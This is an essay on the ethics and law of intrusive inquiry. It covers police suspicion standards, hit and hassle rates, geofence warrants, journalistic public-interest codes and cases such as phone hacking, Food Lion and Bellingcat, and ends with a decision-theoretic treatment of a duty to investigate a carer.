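The harder objection is that honesty would ruin some inquiries. Suppose a landlord tells callers with foreign surnames that a flat has gone when it hasn't. If a housing group asks him whether he does this, he will say no. So the group has two people ring him on the same morning, one with a foreign surname and one without, both claiming the same income and similar references. If he offers a viewing only to the caller without one, and does this again with other pairs, the group has good evidence. American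 fair-housing groups have used this method for decades. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about available flats could sue, although she never meant to rent one.

The testers lie to the landlord, but his complaint is weak. They ask only for what he would tell a real applicant, and they learn only how he treats people who ring him about a flat. Dunn described a commercial version, in which HP's investigators pose as customers or suppliers to catch unauthorised dealers in its products. Undercover reporters defend themselves in much the same way.

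HP could say that honest questions had failed in its case too, since Keyworth had denied everything to Sonsini. But the testers deceive the man whose conduct is in question, while HP's contractors deceived phone clerks whom nobody suspected of anything and whose job was to protect other people's records. An investigator who phoned Keyworth and posed as a reporter would have had a better defence, because he would have been lying to a director who owed the company the truth about the matter, and the phone records of Keyworth's wife would have stayed private.

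## How strong must suspicion be before an intrusive search is allowed?

HP's investigators decided for themselves whether they had enough reason to look at a reporter's phone records, and nobody outside the company reviewed the decision until much later. The police have to give reasons, and for the most intrusive searches they usually have to persuade a judge first. In the United States, these rules generally require better grounds for a more intrusive step.

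Suppose someone is stealing bicycles on Mill Street. With no suspicion of Ben at all, a police officer may watch him in the street and ask him questions, though he may walk away. If she sees him trying bicycle locks, she has **reasonable suspicion** and may stop him briefly. She may also pat him down if she has reason to think he is armed. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), where a detective had watched men pace in front of a shop as if planning to rob it. Officers must be able to state their reasons, so a hunch isn't enough (Ball 2018). If a witness recognises Ben as the man who rode off on her bicycle, the officer has **probable cause** and may arrest him. To search his flat or read his phone, she usually also needs a **warrant**, a judge's written permission.

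A warrant requires no more evidence than probable cause, but someone other than the officer must assess that evidence before the search. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone locations, Justice Elena Kagan writes that a neutral magistrate must find probable cause and that the warrant must describe the search specifically. Because the officer swears to her grounds before she looks, she can't find a bicycle in Ben's flat and only then cite his nervousness as a reason for the search. The description also limits where she may look, so a warrant for a stolen bicycle lets her open the shed but not Ben's letters. This limit works less well for phones, where evidence might be in almost any file.

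It is unclear how much protection the judge provides. In a 2025 study of more than 33,000 warrant reviews in Utah, Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley reported that judges eventually approved about 98 percent of applications, typically after reading for about three minutes. The rate may be high partly because police who know a judge will read their reasons don't apply when those reasons are weak. But a judge who reads for only three minutes may not notice what an officer has left out.

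### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether an intrusion had a clear basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), Britain failed the first test because its rules were too obscure for anyone to know when the police could tap phones.

Proportionality lets judges consider how much the answer matters as well as how likely the police are to find it. In *Buck v. Germany* (2005), the authorities had searched a man's home and business for evidence of who was driving a company car when it was caught speeding. They had reason to suspect his son, and a judge had ordered the search. The court still held, by four votes to three, that the search was out of proportion to a traffic offence, particularly since other evidence was available.

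The American ladder depends less on the seriousness of the offence, because a witness who recognises Ben gives the police probable cause whether he took a bicycle or a child. But American courts do weigh the intrusion in extreme cases. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors have a bullet surgically removed from a suspect, although they had probable cause to think it was evidence. The European test applies that kind of judgement to every intrusion. It would rule out more intrusive searches for petty offences, but an officer would know less clearly in advance what she may do.

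### What probability is probable cause?

In 1982 the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published a survey that asked more than 160 federal judges to express legal standards as percentages. On average they put probable cause at about 45 percent and reasonable suspicion at about 30 percent, but individual answers varied widely. If judges still differ this much, Ben's chance of having his flat searched on the same evidence depends on which judge is on duty.

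Courts nevertheless refuse to name a figure. The Supreme Court requires a "fair probability" of finding evidence and calls probable cause a fluid concept that can't be reduced to a neat set of rules. One reason is that a percentage can be misleading when the judge hasn't heard all the facts. Orin Kerr, a law professor, imagines police asking to search one student's room at a university where a sound study has found drugs in most rooms. Suppose the study's figure is 60 percent. The officer may have picked this student out of spite, or may have already led a sniffer dog past the door, found nothing, and not told the judge. The judge would then see 60 percent when the true chance was much lower.

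In *Hassle*, the law professor Jane Bambauer (2015) changes the case to remove the spite and the missing evidence. Police apply for a warrant to search every dorm room at Harvard, relying on a study that found illegal drugs in 60 percent of them. Probable cause requires less than "more likely than not", so 60 percent should be enough, but no judge would sign the warrant. The usual explanation is that the study contains no evidence about any particular student. Bambauer finds this unsatisfactory because all suspicion rests on generalisations. A detective who thinks that Ben is a thief because he tried several locks is relying on what people who try locks usually do.

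### Hit rates and hassle rates

Bambauer thinks courts are protecting people other than the suspect. She distinguishes the **hit rate**, the share of searches that find evidence, from the **hassle rate**, the share of innocent people whom the police search. The hassle rate can be very high even when the hit rate is respectable.

Suppose half the people in a city of 100,000 have committed some common offence, and the police search everyone. Half the people they search are guilty, so the hit rate is 50 percent, but they search every innocent person, so the hassle rate is 100 percent. Now suppose only 100 people have committed a rarer crime, and a computer program flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 99,900 innocent people. If the police search only the people flagged, the hit rate is again 50 percent, but the hassle rate is about 0.09 percent.

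The table also includes Bambauer's Harvard case, assuming that each of the 6,000 students has a separate room, and a variation in which the police search only ten randomly chosen rooms.

| Search | Innocent people | Innocent people searched | Hit rate | Hassle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, common offence | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Those the program flags, rare crime | 99,900 | 90 | 50% | 0.09% |
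| Every Harvard room | 2,400 | 2,400 | 60% | 100% |
| Ten random Harvard rooms | 2,400 | about 4 | 60% | 0.17% |

Bambauer finds signs that courts already care about hassle. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a drugs agent stopped a man at an airport partly because he had arrived from Fort Lauderdale early in the morning with only a shoulder bag. The Supreme Court objected that this described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". Traditional police methods also kept hassle low without anyone planning it, because an officer can watch only one street corner at a time, a limit that doesn't apply to software that scans every camera in a city.

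The ten random rooms are the best test of whether hassle explains everything. Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, says Bambauer would grant that warrant. Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, also defend randomised searches, arguing that most modern suspicion concerns groups anyway. A random draw gives an officer no chance to single anyone out, and being drawn implies no more about a student than the landlord's random sample implied about an applicant. But one of the four innocent students could still complain that the police searched her room because of what her neighbours did. Bambauer can reply that the police already search people who have done nothing unusual, such as drivers whose cars set off a sniffer dog by mistake. In three federal cases she cites, the dogs were right 54, 60 and 92 percent of the time.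 The student's complaint still seems reasonable, since a dog at least reacts to something about the car.

The hassle rate also depends on whom one counts. Searching every Harvard room produces a hassle rate of 100 percent among Harvard students, but the same 2,400 fruitless searches would produce a rate of 2.4 percent in a surrounding population of 100,000 innocent people. A police force could make almost any search look mild by choosing a large enough population. Bambauer refers to the "relevant population", and a court would have to decide what that was before it could use the rate.

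### Profiling

Profiling means treating membership of a group, such as a race, as grounds for suspicion. Suppose that 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another carry illegal weapons, that each group has 100,000 members, and that the police can search 10,000 people. If they draw 5,000 at random from each group, they find 150 weapons, and an innocent member of either group has a 5 percent chance of being searched. If they draw all 10,000 from the first group, they find 200 weapons, but the burden on innocent people falls entirely on that group, whose innocent members now have a 10 percent chance of being searched while those in the other group have none.

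This would be unfair even if the 2 percent figure were accurate. The people searched can't avoid suspicion by behaving differently, and 98 percent of them have done nothing wrong, so belonging to the group falls far short of justifying a search under either standard. Each person searched also learns what the officer thinks of people like him, as the applicants with foreign surnames did from the landlord's requests.

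The scale of New York City's police stops makes these costs visible. Bambauer reports nearly 1.3 million stops in 2010 and 2011, of which 6 percent led to an arrest and another 6 percent to a summons. The remaining stops, more than 1.1 million, were fruitless. If nobody had been stopped twice, they would have affected about 14 percent of the city's roughly 8.3 million people. In 1997 and 1998, the department's Street Crime Unit made 45,000 stops, of which 21 percent led to an arrest.

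In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), Judge Shira Scheindlin found that 52 percent of these stops between 2004 and mid-2012 were of Black people and 10 percent were of white people, while the city's population was about 23 percent Black and 33 percent white. Relative to population, the police therefore stopped Black people about seven and a half times as often as white people. The city replied that the racial makeup of the people it stopped matched that of known crime suspects. Scheindlin thought this was the wrong comparison, because nearly nine in ten of the people stopped had done nothing that justified even a summons. If the police are mostly stopping innocent people, the makeup of the criminal population is a poor guide to whom they should expect to stop.

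The hit rates supported her. Officers found weapons in 1.0 percent of stops of Black people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people, which suggests that they needed less evidence to stop a Black person. The difference doesn't prove this, because a hit rate averages strong cases with weak ones. If officers stopped white people mainly when they saw the outline of a gun, the hit rate for white people would be higher even if officers required the same minimum evidence for both groups. But hit rates this low make most of the stops hard to defend, whatever explains the difference. Scheindlin ruled that the city's practices were unconstitutional.

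Vague grounds make biased stops hard to detect. Officers cited "furtive movements" in 42 percent of the New York stops documented between 2004 and 2009. They cited a "high-crime area" in about 55 percent, and almost as often in the precincts with the least crime. Justice Thurgood Marshall listed behaviour that courts had let drug agents treat as suspicious in air travellers, including leaving the plane first, last and from the middle. In *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, Mejia (2026) argues that New York's graduated rules for police encounters still let officers use such labels to justify more intrusion at each stage. Mejia would require officers to have articulable suspicion of a crime before they start any encounter. Under that rule, the officer on Mill Street couldn't approach Ben with questions until she had seen him touch a lock.

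### Listening to one conversation and not the next

Even well-founded suspicion usually concerns only a small part of what a search turns up. If police tap Ben's phone to catch a bicycle thief, they will also hear his sister talk about her treatment. US law deals with this through **minimisation**, which limits the information police may collect, keep and pass on. The same kind of limit applies to foreign intelligence.

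Under the federal wiretap law of 1968, investigators must explain to a judge why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. Most American searches don't legally require investigators to look for less intrusive means first. A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it, and agents must minimise the interception of irrelevant conversations. In practice, an agent may stop listening when Ben's sister calls, then check briefly from time to time in case the subject has changed.

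The Supreme Court weakened this duty in *Scott v. United States* (1978). Agents had listened to virtually all the calls on a line, although only about 40 percent concerned drugs. The Court held that they had acted reasonably, since many of the other calls were very short or ambiguous. It judged what the agents did, not whether they had tried to minimise. The ruling has some merit, because nobody can tell from the first ten seconds what a call is about, but it gives agents little reason to stop listening.

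Minimisation also matters when a computer program does the collecting. Bambauer describes a 2011 ruling by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees national security spying in the United States. The National Security Agency was supposed to target foreign communications. The court checked a sample and found that only 0.197 percent of what one surveillance programme collected was purely domestic. But the programme collected nearly 12 million communications in six months, so the court estimated that it took in 48,000 to 56,000 domestic ones a year. The court held that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's limit on searches, partly because the agency hadn't done enough to minimise.

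Bambauer calls this a ruling about hassle but doubts its result, since 56,000 communications among 300 million Americans is a rate of about 0.02 percent. By her measure, the agency's error was small. The court was also troubled by the absolute number, which seems reasonable, since the country's size did not make things any better for the people whose messages the agency took.

### Starting from a place or a search term

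Police investigating a string of robberies of Radio Shack shops obtained a week of Timothy Carpenter's phone-location records from his phone company, using a court order that required less than probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this was a search and that police generally need a warrant for it. The government had argued that Carpenter gave up his claim to privacy by letting the company have the records. The Court answered that people can hardly live without phones, so they don't share their movements in any ordinary sense. The records also let police retrace anyone's past movements, which officers in cars could never have done.

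The police already suspected Carpenter when they asked for his records. With a **geofence warrant**, they start from a place instead of a suspect and ask a company whose phones were there. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. According to witnesses and camera footage, he seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police couldn't identify him. A magistrate let them ask Google which phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google listed 19, without names. The police chose nine and got two hours of their movements, including outside the 150-metre radius, then chose three and got the names linked to them, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026)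 reports that officers later found nearly $100,000 in cash and a pistol in his home, and that police say he confessed.

If one of the 19 was the robber, each had on average about a 5 percent chance of being guilty. The average was 11 percent for the nine and 33 percent for the three. On these figures, nobody would have had probable cause to search any of the 19 individually. The government says this is the wrong calculation, because the police searched Google's records, which they had good reason to think would help. Chatrie's lawyers count every account Google had to check, which would make the chance almost zero for each. They say the police searched first and found grounds for suspicion afterwards, as Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) reports, and that police could draw the same circle around a church or a political rally.

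On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. The justices left a lower court, the Fourth Circuit, to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether the police had probable cause and a specific enough description at each step. Even if the warrant was invalid, the Fourth Circuit may let prosecutors use the evidence because officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the ruling would therefore make no difference to Chatrie.

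Widening the search in steps is sensible in principle, because the police see more about each person only as their grounds improve. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that no judge supervised the steps. The warrant gave no criteria for choosing the nine or the three. The police asked for more data on all 19 and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even then, three of the nine phones led to places that included homes, a school and a hospital. A better warrant would have required the officers to return to the magistrate before each step and explain whom they had chosen and why.

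In September, the Fourth Circuit was asked to declare the search unconstitutional (Quinlan 2026, *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards*). By October 20 the court had scheduled argument (Mealey's 2026, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*), so the warrant's validity was still undecided that autumn. Pennsylvania's highest court has also agreed to hear a challenge to a geofence warrant (Lowrey 2026, *Pa. Justices To Review Geofence Challenge Post-Chatrie*). Google moved its location histories onto users' own phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

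Police can also start from a search term. After a house fire in Denver killed five members of a family in 2020, detectives asked Google who had recently looked up the address, and the answer led them to a group of teenagers. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that people have a protected interest in their search histories, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on their warrant in good faith. In 2025 the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, concluded that people have no such interest because they know Google records what they type. That reasoning looks weaker now, since the *Chatrie* majority denied that people give up their privacy merely by doing ordinary things on a phone. But *Chatrie* was about location data, and the majority didn't decide the question for search terms.

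### What private inquirers can borrow

The Fourth Amendment restricts officials, so it doesn't protect Ben from Anna or a reporter from HP. Private inquirers can still adopt some of its procedure. Anna could write down what she wants to know and why before she looks. That would make it harder to treat whatever she found as what had worried her. She could look only where the answer is likely to be, and stop once she has it.

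Companies can also have a check like an independent judge if they give someone outside the investigation the power to refuse a search. At HP, Hunsaker was the ethics lawyer and also ran the inquiry, so the person best placed to object to obtaining the phone records was the one who wanted them. Anna has no such check. A friend might talk her out of searching, but Ben would have reason to object to the friend hearing about him too.

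The legal threshold doesn't transfer to private people. A neighbour who is 90 percent sure that Ben has her bicycle has far more than probable cause, but she may not search his flat. The police may, because the public has given them that job, along with training, rules and courts to answer to. Private people also need proof less often. Anna can put off the lease without proving that Ben is a thief, which the state must do before it punishes him. She also can't choose to forget what she has read, whereas a court can sometimes exclude illegally obtained evidence from a trial.

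Hassle rates are of little use to Anna, who is checking one person, but they matter to any organisation that checks thousands. Suppose a university runs 20,000 essays through software that looks for cheating, and 1,000 of the essays are copied. The software flags 900 of those and 900 honest ones. Half the flagged essays are copied, and the hassle rate, the share of honest essays that are flagged, is about 4.7 percent. If the university asks each of the 1,800 authors to explain an argument from the essay, the honest ones lose ten minutes and have some worry. If it demands their laptops, it will read the private files of up to 900 students who did their own work.

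## When does the public interest justify intrusion by journalists and online investigators?

Journalists investigate people without a warrant, and the people they investigate often have good reason to lie. Press codes therefore usually let a reporter intrude or deceive if the story matters enough to the public, she has grounds for suspicion before she starts, no less intrusive method would work, and an editor records why he approved it.

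Most large British newspapers have agreed by contract to follow such a code, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. Clause 2 of the current text, *The Code in full* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2025), entitles everyone to respect for their private life, including their digital communications. Clause 10 forbids hidden cameras, the interception of calls or messages, and "accessing digitally-held information without consent". It generally allows reporters to misrepresent themselves only when doing so is in the public interest and they can't get the material by other means.

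Both clauses have a public interest exception. The committee's examples include exposing crime, protecting public health, and preventing someone from misleading the public. Editors who rely on the exception must show that they reasonably believed the intrusion would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and must explain how they reached that decision at the time.

Suppose two former nurses separately tell a newspaper that a care home sedates its residents at night to save on staff. The residents' health is important, and the nurses' accounts are grounds for suspicion. The reporter should first read inspection reports and talk to relatives, but relatives aren't there at night and the manager would deny everything. Her editor might then let her take a job as a night cleaner. It would be proportionate for her to watch the medicine round, but not to photograph every resident's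 medical file.

The weak point in this procedure is that the editor who applies the test also wants the story. IPSO can examine the editor's reasons afterwards, but it usually does so in response to a complaint, and people who don't know that a reporter has listened to their messages can't complain.

### Hunches and fishing

The committee's handbook, *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), tells editors, "Fishing expeditions are not allowed." They need credible evidence that an investigation will uncover something in the public interest and a reasonable belief that everyone they investigate is involved. They can't defend an investigation by pointing to what it uncovered.

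Suppose a newspaper secretly listens to the voicemail of 200 politicians, with no reason to suspect any of them, and finds that four take bribes. Another investigates only ten politicians, about whom it has good tips, and also finds four. Both papers publish four true stories about corruption, so their readers can't tell the methods apart. But the first paper has intruded on 196 innocent politicians and the second on six. A successful search can't show whether the paper was justified, because the unsuccessful searches aren't published. The justification depends on the evidence the paper had beforehand, so an editor's dated record of that evidence serves the same purpose as a police officer's sworn statement before a search.

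A committee paper in the Discover Leveson archive, which holds evidence from a public inquiry into the British press, discusses an earlier draft of this guidance. The drafters required a reasonable prospect of success and deliberately avoided subjective ideas such as "integrity of motive". Leaving out motive seems sensible, since a reporter who loathes a minister may still have good evidence against him, and outsiders can check evidence more easily than motives.

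Judging an investigation by its grounds also protects reporters who find nothing. After the suicide of Olive Cooke, an elderly campaigner who had received many charity appeals, a Sun reporter went undercover at a call centre that had worked for three of the charities that contacted her, and found no breach of any law or regulation. IPSO still rejected the company's complaint, partly because the lack of a breach was relevant to whether the law was strict enough.

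The Sun had fairly weak grounds for suspecting this particular company. But its reporter only attended a training day and collected nothing confidential about identifiable people. IPSO requires less evidence to justify subterfuge when the intrusion is small, just as a less intrusive police search requires less evidence.

IPSO also accepted a more serious deception. In 2014 a freelance reporter posed online as a young female Conservative activist, and Brooks Newmark, a government minister, sent the account an explicit picture of himself. The Sunday Mirror published the story and he resigned. IPSO found that the reporter had credible evidence and no other way to pursue the story, and that he had escalated the exchange only as Newmark did. But the account used photographs of real women without their knowledge. They had grounds for complaint however badly Newmark behaved, and the newspaper later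 apologised to them.

### Phone hacking at the News of the World

The private investigator Glenn Mulcaire and reporters at the News of the World, a British Sunday newspaper, listened to other people's voicemail, often by dialling in and entering a default PIN. A court jailed Mulcaire and the paper's royal editor in 2007. In 2011 police said Mulcaire's notes pointed to nearly 5,800 possible victims.

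Most of the News of the World's phone hacking fails the first step of the public interest test, because the paper was looking for gossip. The case of Milly Dowler, who disappeared in 2002 at age 13, is harder, because few journalistic purposes are more important than finding a missing child. The paper heard a message on her phone from a recruitment agency, concluded that she might be alive and looking for work, and sent reporters to a factory. The agency had called the wrong number, and Dowler was already dead.

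The paper could have given any lead to the police, who were already searching for her and could get her messages lawfully. So even if its purpose was good, it had a less intrusive and probably more effective option. When the Guardian reported the hacking of her phone in July 2011, public anger led to the closure of the News of the World within a week. In 2014 a court sentenced its former editor Andy Coulson to 18 months in prison for conspiring to intercept voicemail. English law had no public interest defence to that crime, so a well-kept record would not have protected him from conviction.

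### Undercover at Food Lion

In early 1992, producers at the American broadcaster ABC received a report that Food Lion supermarkets were mixing out-of-date beef with fresh beef, bleaching rank meat and changing expiry dates. Two reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, used false identities and references to get jobs there. They worked a combined three weeks and secretly recorded about 45 hours of video, some of which ABC broadcast that November.

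Food Lion sued over how ABC got the footage and did not challenge its truth in court. The jury awarded about $1,400 in compensation and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. The Fourth Circuit reduced the total award to $2 on appeal in *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999).

The judges rejected the fraud claim because the lies on the application forms hadn't cost Food Lion anything it could recover. It had paid the reporters for work they did, and one supervisor had said that Dale would "make a good meat wrapper". The lies alone didn't make the reporters trespassers either. If they did, a restaurant critic who hid her identity would also be trespassing. But the judges did find disloyalty and trespass, with damages of $1 for each, because Dale and Barnett had filmed in areas closed to the public, against the interests of a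 company that was paying them.

Food Lion also wanted compensation for the sales it lost after the broadcast. The judges refused because the company hadn't tried to prove that ABC had knowingly or recklessly broadcast something false. Floyd Abrams, a media lawyer who had filed a brief supporting ABC, told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the lawsuit was an attempt to get around the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

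ABC does fairly well on the public interest test. Unsafe meat is a matter of public importance, the producers had a specific report before they started, and no manager would have changed an expiry date in front of a known journalist. ABC does less well on proportionality, because the reporters also filmed in the staff break room, and workers who chatted there had their own grounds for complaint. Judge Paul Niemeyer, who dissented on the fraud claim, wrote that one reporter filmed a dirty meat grinder when a loyal employee would have cleaned it, and that the reporters baited colleagues into breaking the rules. If he was right, the reporters helped cause some of the conduct they filmed.

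### A suspect whom nobody had charged

ZXC, as the courts called him, ran a regional division of a publicly listed company. According to *Supreme Court judgment on criminal suspects' privacy rights*, an account by the barristers' group 5RB, a British law-enforcement body was investigating him for fraud, bribery and corruption, and sent a foreign state a letter asking for legal assistance. Bloomberg, the financial news company, published an article using information from the letter before anyone had charged him. He sued for misuse of private information and won in three courts.

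In February 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a person under criminal investigation generally has a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until charged. The judges reasoned that the public tends to treat suspicion as guilt, and that a later finding of innocence may not repair the damage. A court must still weigh that expectation against freedom of expression. Crimeline's *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)* (2022) reports that a judge in the court below had stressed that circumstances may justify an exception to the rule.

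Bloomberg's editor-in-chief responded with an editorial headed "U.K. Judges Are Helping the Next Robert Maxwell", according to *Bloomberg v ZXC*, a commentary on the legal blog Panopticon. Maxwell, a newspaper owner, plundered his companies' pension funds, and an earlier warning would have helped many people. The objection has some force, because investigations can last for years without investors and employees knowing about them.

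But the ruling protects information about the investigation, not about the underlying conduct. If Bloomberg had obtained its own proof that ZXC had paid a bribe, it would have had a much better case for publishing. A leaked letter shows only that officials suspect him, and a reporter who repeats it relies on grounds she hasn't tested. The ruling does more harm when the investigation itself is the story, for example if police have dropped a case under political pressure, and a court should then give the public interest more weight.

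### Publishing what someone else took

Bloomberg might seem blameless because it had neither written nor stolen the letter. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *Bartnicki v Vopper* (2001). During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school, an unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. An opponent of the union passed the tape to the press, and the radio host Frederick Vopper broadcast it.

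The Supreme Court accepted that the interception was illegal and that Vopper had reason to know it, but held by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected him. He had played no part in the interception and had obtained the tape lawfully, and the tape dealt with a matter of public concern, a category that doesn't include trade secrets or domestic gossip. Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, whose votes the majority needed, joined on the narrow ground that the call contained a threat of physical harm.

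The government argued that punishing broadcasters would discourage eavesdropping. The majority replied that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and that the eavesdropper is nearly always known. In this case the eavesdropper was unknown and may well have wanted the publicity the tape received. The dissenters worried that people would speak less freely on the phone. The risks of encouraging eavesdropping and inhibiting private conversation both give editors a moral reason to be reluctant to publish such recordings, even where the law protects them.

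Vopper's defence also fails for anyone who asked for the material. An editor who tells people she pays for private recordings is responsible for them in much the same way as a client who hires someone to lie on the phone. British editors are even more restricted, because clause 10 covers publishing intercepted material as well as obtaining it. The Codebook also requires them to justify an investigation that a freelance brings them as if it were their own.

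A Florida case shows how hard it can be to decide whether a journalist obtained material improperly. Tim Burke found and distributed unaired parts of a Fox News interview in which the musician Ye made antisemitic remarks. *USA v. Burke*, a summary by the ACLU of Florida, reports his claim that anyone with the right web address could have opened the unencrypted video feeds. Fox told the FBI that someone had hacked them. A judge dismissed seven wiretapping charges in September 2025, and a year later prosecutors moved to abandon their appeal, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026). The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker lists six computer fraud charges and one conspiracy charge as still pending. Because Burke found the feeds himself, he needs to show that his own access was lawful, which depends on whether an unpublished address counts as a restriction on access.

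### Investigators without an editor

After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013, Reddit users searched photographs of the crowd for men with large bags. Three days later the FBI published blurred pictures of two suspects. Some users thought one looked like Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month, and a false rumour spread that police had named him on their radio. Strangers sent abuse to the page his family had set up to find him. The bombers were two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi's body was found a few days later, and he had probably died before the attack.

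The FBI had looked for whoever put down a bag where the second bomb exploded, while Reddit's users looked first for people with bags and then relied on a facial resemblance. If one young man in 10,000 looked as much like the blurred picture as Tripathi did, about 1,500 of the roughly 15 million men aged 18 to 24 in the United States would match. The resemblance might have justified a private call to the police, but not publishing his name. No individual user had to write down the grounds for accusing him, and each could think that somebody else had checked.

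Volunteers can do much better than this. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, the investigative group Bellingcat traced the launcher by matching buildings and road signs in publicly posted images. It linked the launcher to a specific Russian brigade, and an international team of prosecutors reached the same conclusion in 2018. When Bellingcat reported on the brigade's soldiers, it gave the prosecutors the full report and obscured names and faces in the public version. If it had made a mistake about a soldier, trained investigators could have corrected it before his neighbours heard.

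The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the University of California's Human Rights Center and the UN human rights office first published in 2020, tells investigators to collect information only if they can state a purpose for it, the information is necessary for that purpose, and the amount is proportionate. These conditions apply even to investigators who never need to enter a private system. Under them, nobody could justify buying everyone's phone locations to see what turned up, as The Pillar's vendor made possible.

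The Protocol also asks investigators to assess security risks before they begin, including risks to people who posted the material or appear in it. Suppose a man on his balcony films soldiers shooting a prisoner and puts the video online. An investigator compares the view with satellite pictures and identifies the balcony. She may need to name the street to prove where the killing happened, but if she publishes the balcony's location, she tells the soldiers where he lives. She may also endanger him by contacting him from an account the soldiers can monitor.

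AI tools let people with no training make such inferences. In June 2025, Bellingcat published a test in which 20 AI models tried to work out where 25 of its staff's travel photographs were taken. Some of OpenAI's models did better than Google Lens, the image search tool that investigators commonly used, but even the best made mistakes. A careful investigator can treat a model's answer as a lead and check it against street images. But the soldiers can use the same tool, which leaves the man on the balcony worse off.

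AI can also create false evidence. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released grainy photographs of a person of interest, and internet users posted versions sharpened with AI. The software can't recover facial details that the camera didn't capture, so it generates plausible ones. Anyone who compares the result with photographs of real people may find a close match to the generated details rather than to the person the camera recorded.

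### Do good results excuse bad methods?

Suppose a reporter listens to a politician's voicemail on a hunch and hears him arranging a murder. She should go to the police at once, and most people would be glad she listened. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences might say she was right to listen.

The reporter should act on what she heard because a life is at stake. But when she dialled, she had no more reason to expect a murder plot than any other reporter listening to any other politician, and the same hunch would have led her to intrude on hundreds of people who were planning nothing. Even someone who cares only about consequences has to give reporters advice they can follow before they know what they will find. If an unlikely discovery could make her search right, the Sun's failure to find a breach at the call centre should have made its investigation wrong, and few people who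 defend undercover reporting would accept that.

Good results may still affect how we should respond to a wrong. A court might reasonably fine the reporter less than one who had listened for gossip, and the politician has little claim to an apology for being prevented from killing someone. But his sister, who left a message about her divorce on the same phone, can still expect an apology.

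## How far do these costs limit a duty to find out before acting?

Unlike reporters, who usually choose what to investigate, some people have to find something out because someone depends on them. Suppose Ruth's elderly mother has a live-in carer, Irene, who does the shopping with the mother's bank card. Some cash seems to be missing, and Ruth must decide whether to keep Irene. She could probably find out whether Irene is stealing by hiding a camera in the kitchen, where her mother keeps her purse.

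Ruth should look into it because she has other duties, to protect her mother and to treat Irene fairly. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should make sure nobody is standing behind the car before backing up, because he must not run anyone over. Philosophers call a duty of this kind derivative. In an example from Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, someone who must collect a friend from the airport at 9:30, and can do so only by leaving home before 8:45, has a derivative duty to leave by then.

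A derivative duty extends only as far as the duties it derives from. If nothing Ruth could learn would change what she does about Irene, she has no derivative duty to investigate. But this doesn't settle how she should count a wrong she would do to Irene by investigating, and there are at least four views about that.

On the weighing view, the wrong done by inquiring is a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. On the constraint view, Ruth may not wrong Irene except in an emergency, however much she would gain. On the threshold view, she may intrude only if she has a certain degree of suspicion. On the exclusion view, evidence that she could get only by wronging someone is not evidence she ought to have.

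### Pricing the camera

Suppose we can measure everything that matters morally to the decision in the same units. Keeping a dishonest carer results in a loss of 100, dismissing an honest one results in a loss of 20, and dismissing a dishonest one or keeping an honest one results in no loss. Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Irene is stealing.

Keeping Irene has an expected cost of 10 (a 10 percent chance of 100), and dismissing her has an expected cost of 18 (a 90 percent chance of 20), so without more evidence she should keep Irene. With perfect information, she would dismiss Irene only if Irene was a thief. That would reduce the expected cost from 10 to 0, so the information is worth 10. If the camera would provide perfect information, but the wrong it does to Irene counts as 15, she shouldn't install it.

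Ruth could also go through her mother's bank statements, with her mother's permission. Suppose this catches half of all thefts, never raises a false alarm, and costs 1 in time and trouble. It would reduce the expected cost from 10 to 5, so it is worth 5. That is more than the 1 it costs, so she should do it. The table shows how these values change with her suspicion.

| Chance that Irene is stealing | Expected cost of keeping her | Expected cost of dismissing her | Value of perfect information | Value of the statement check |
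|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 40 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
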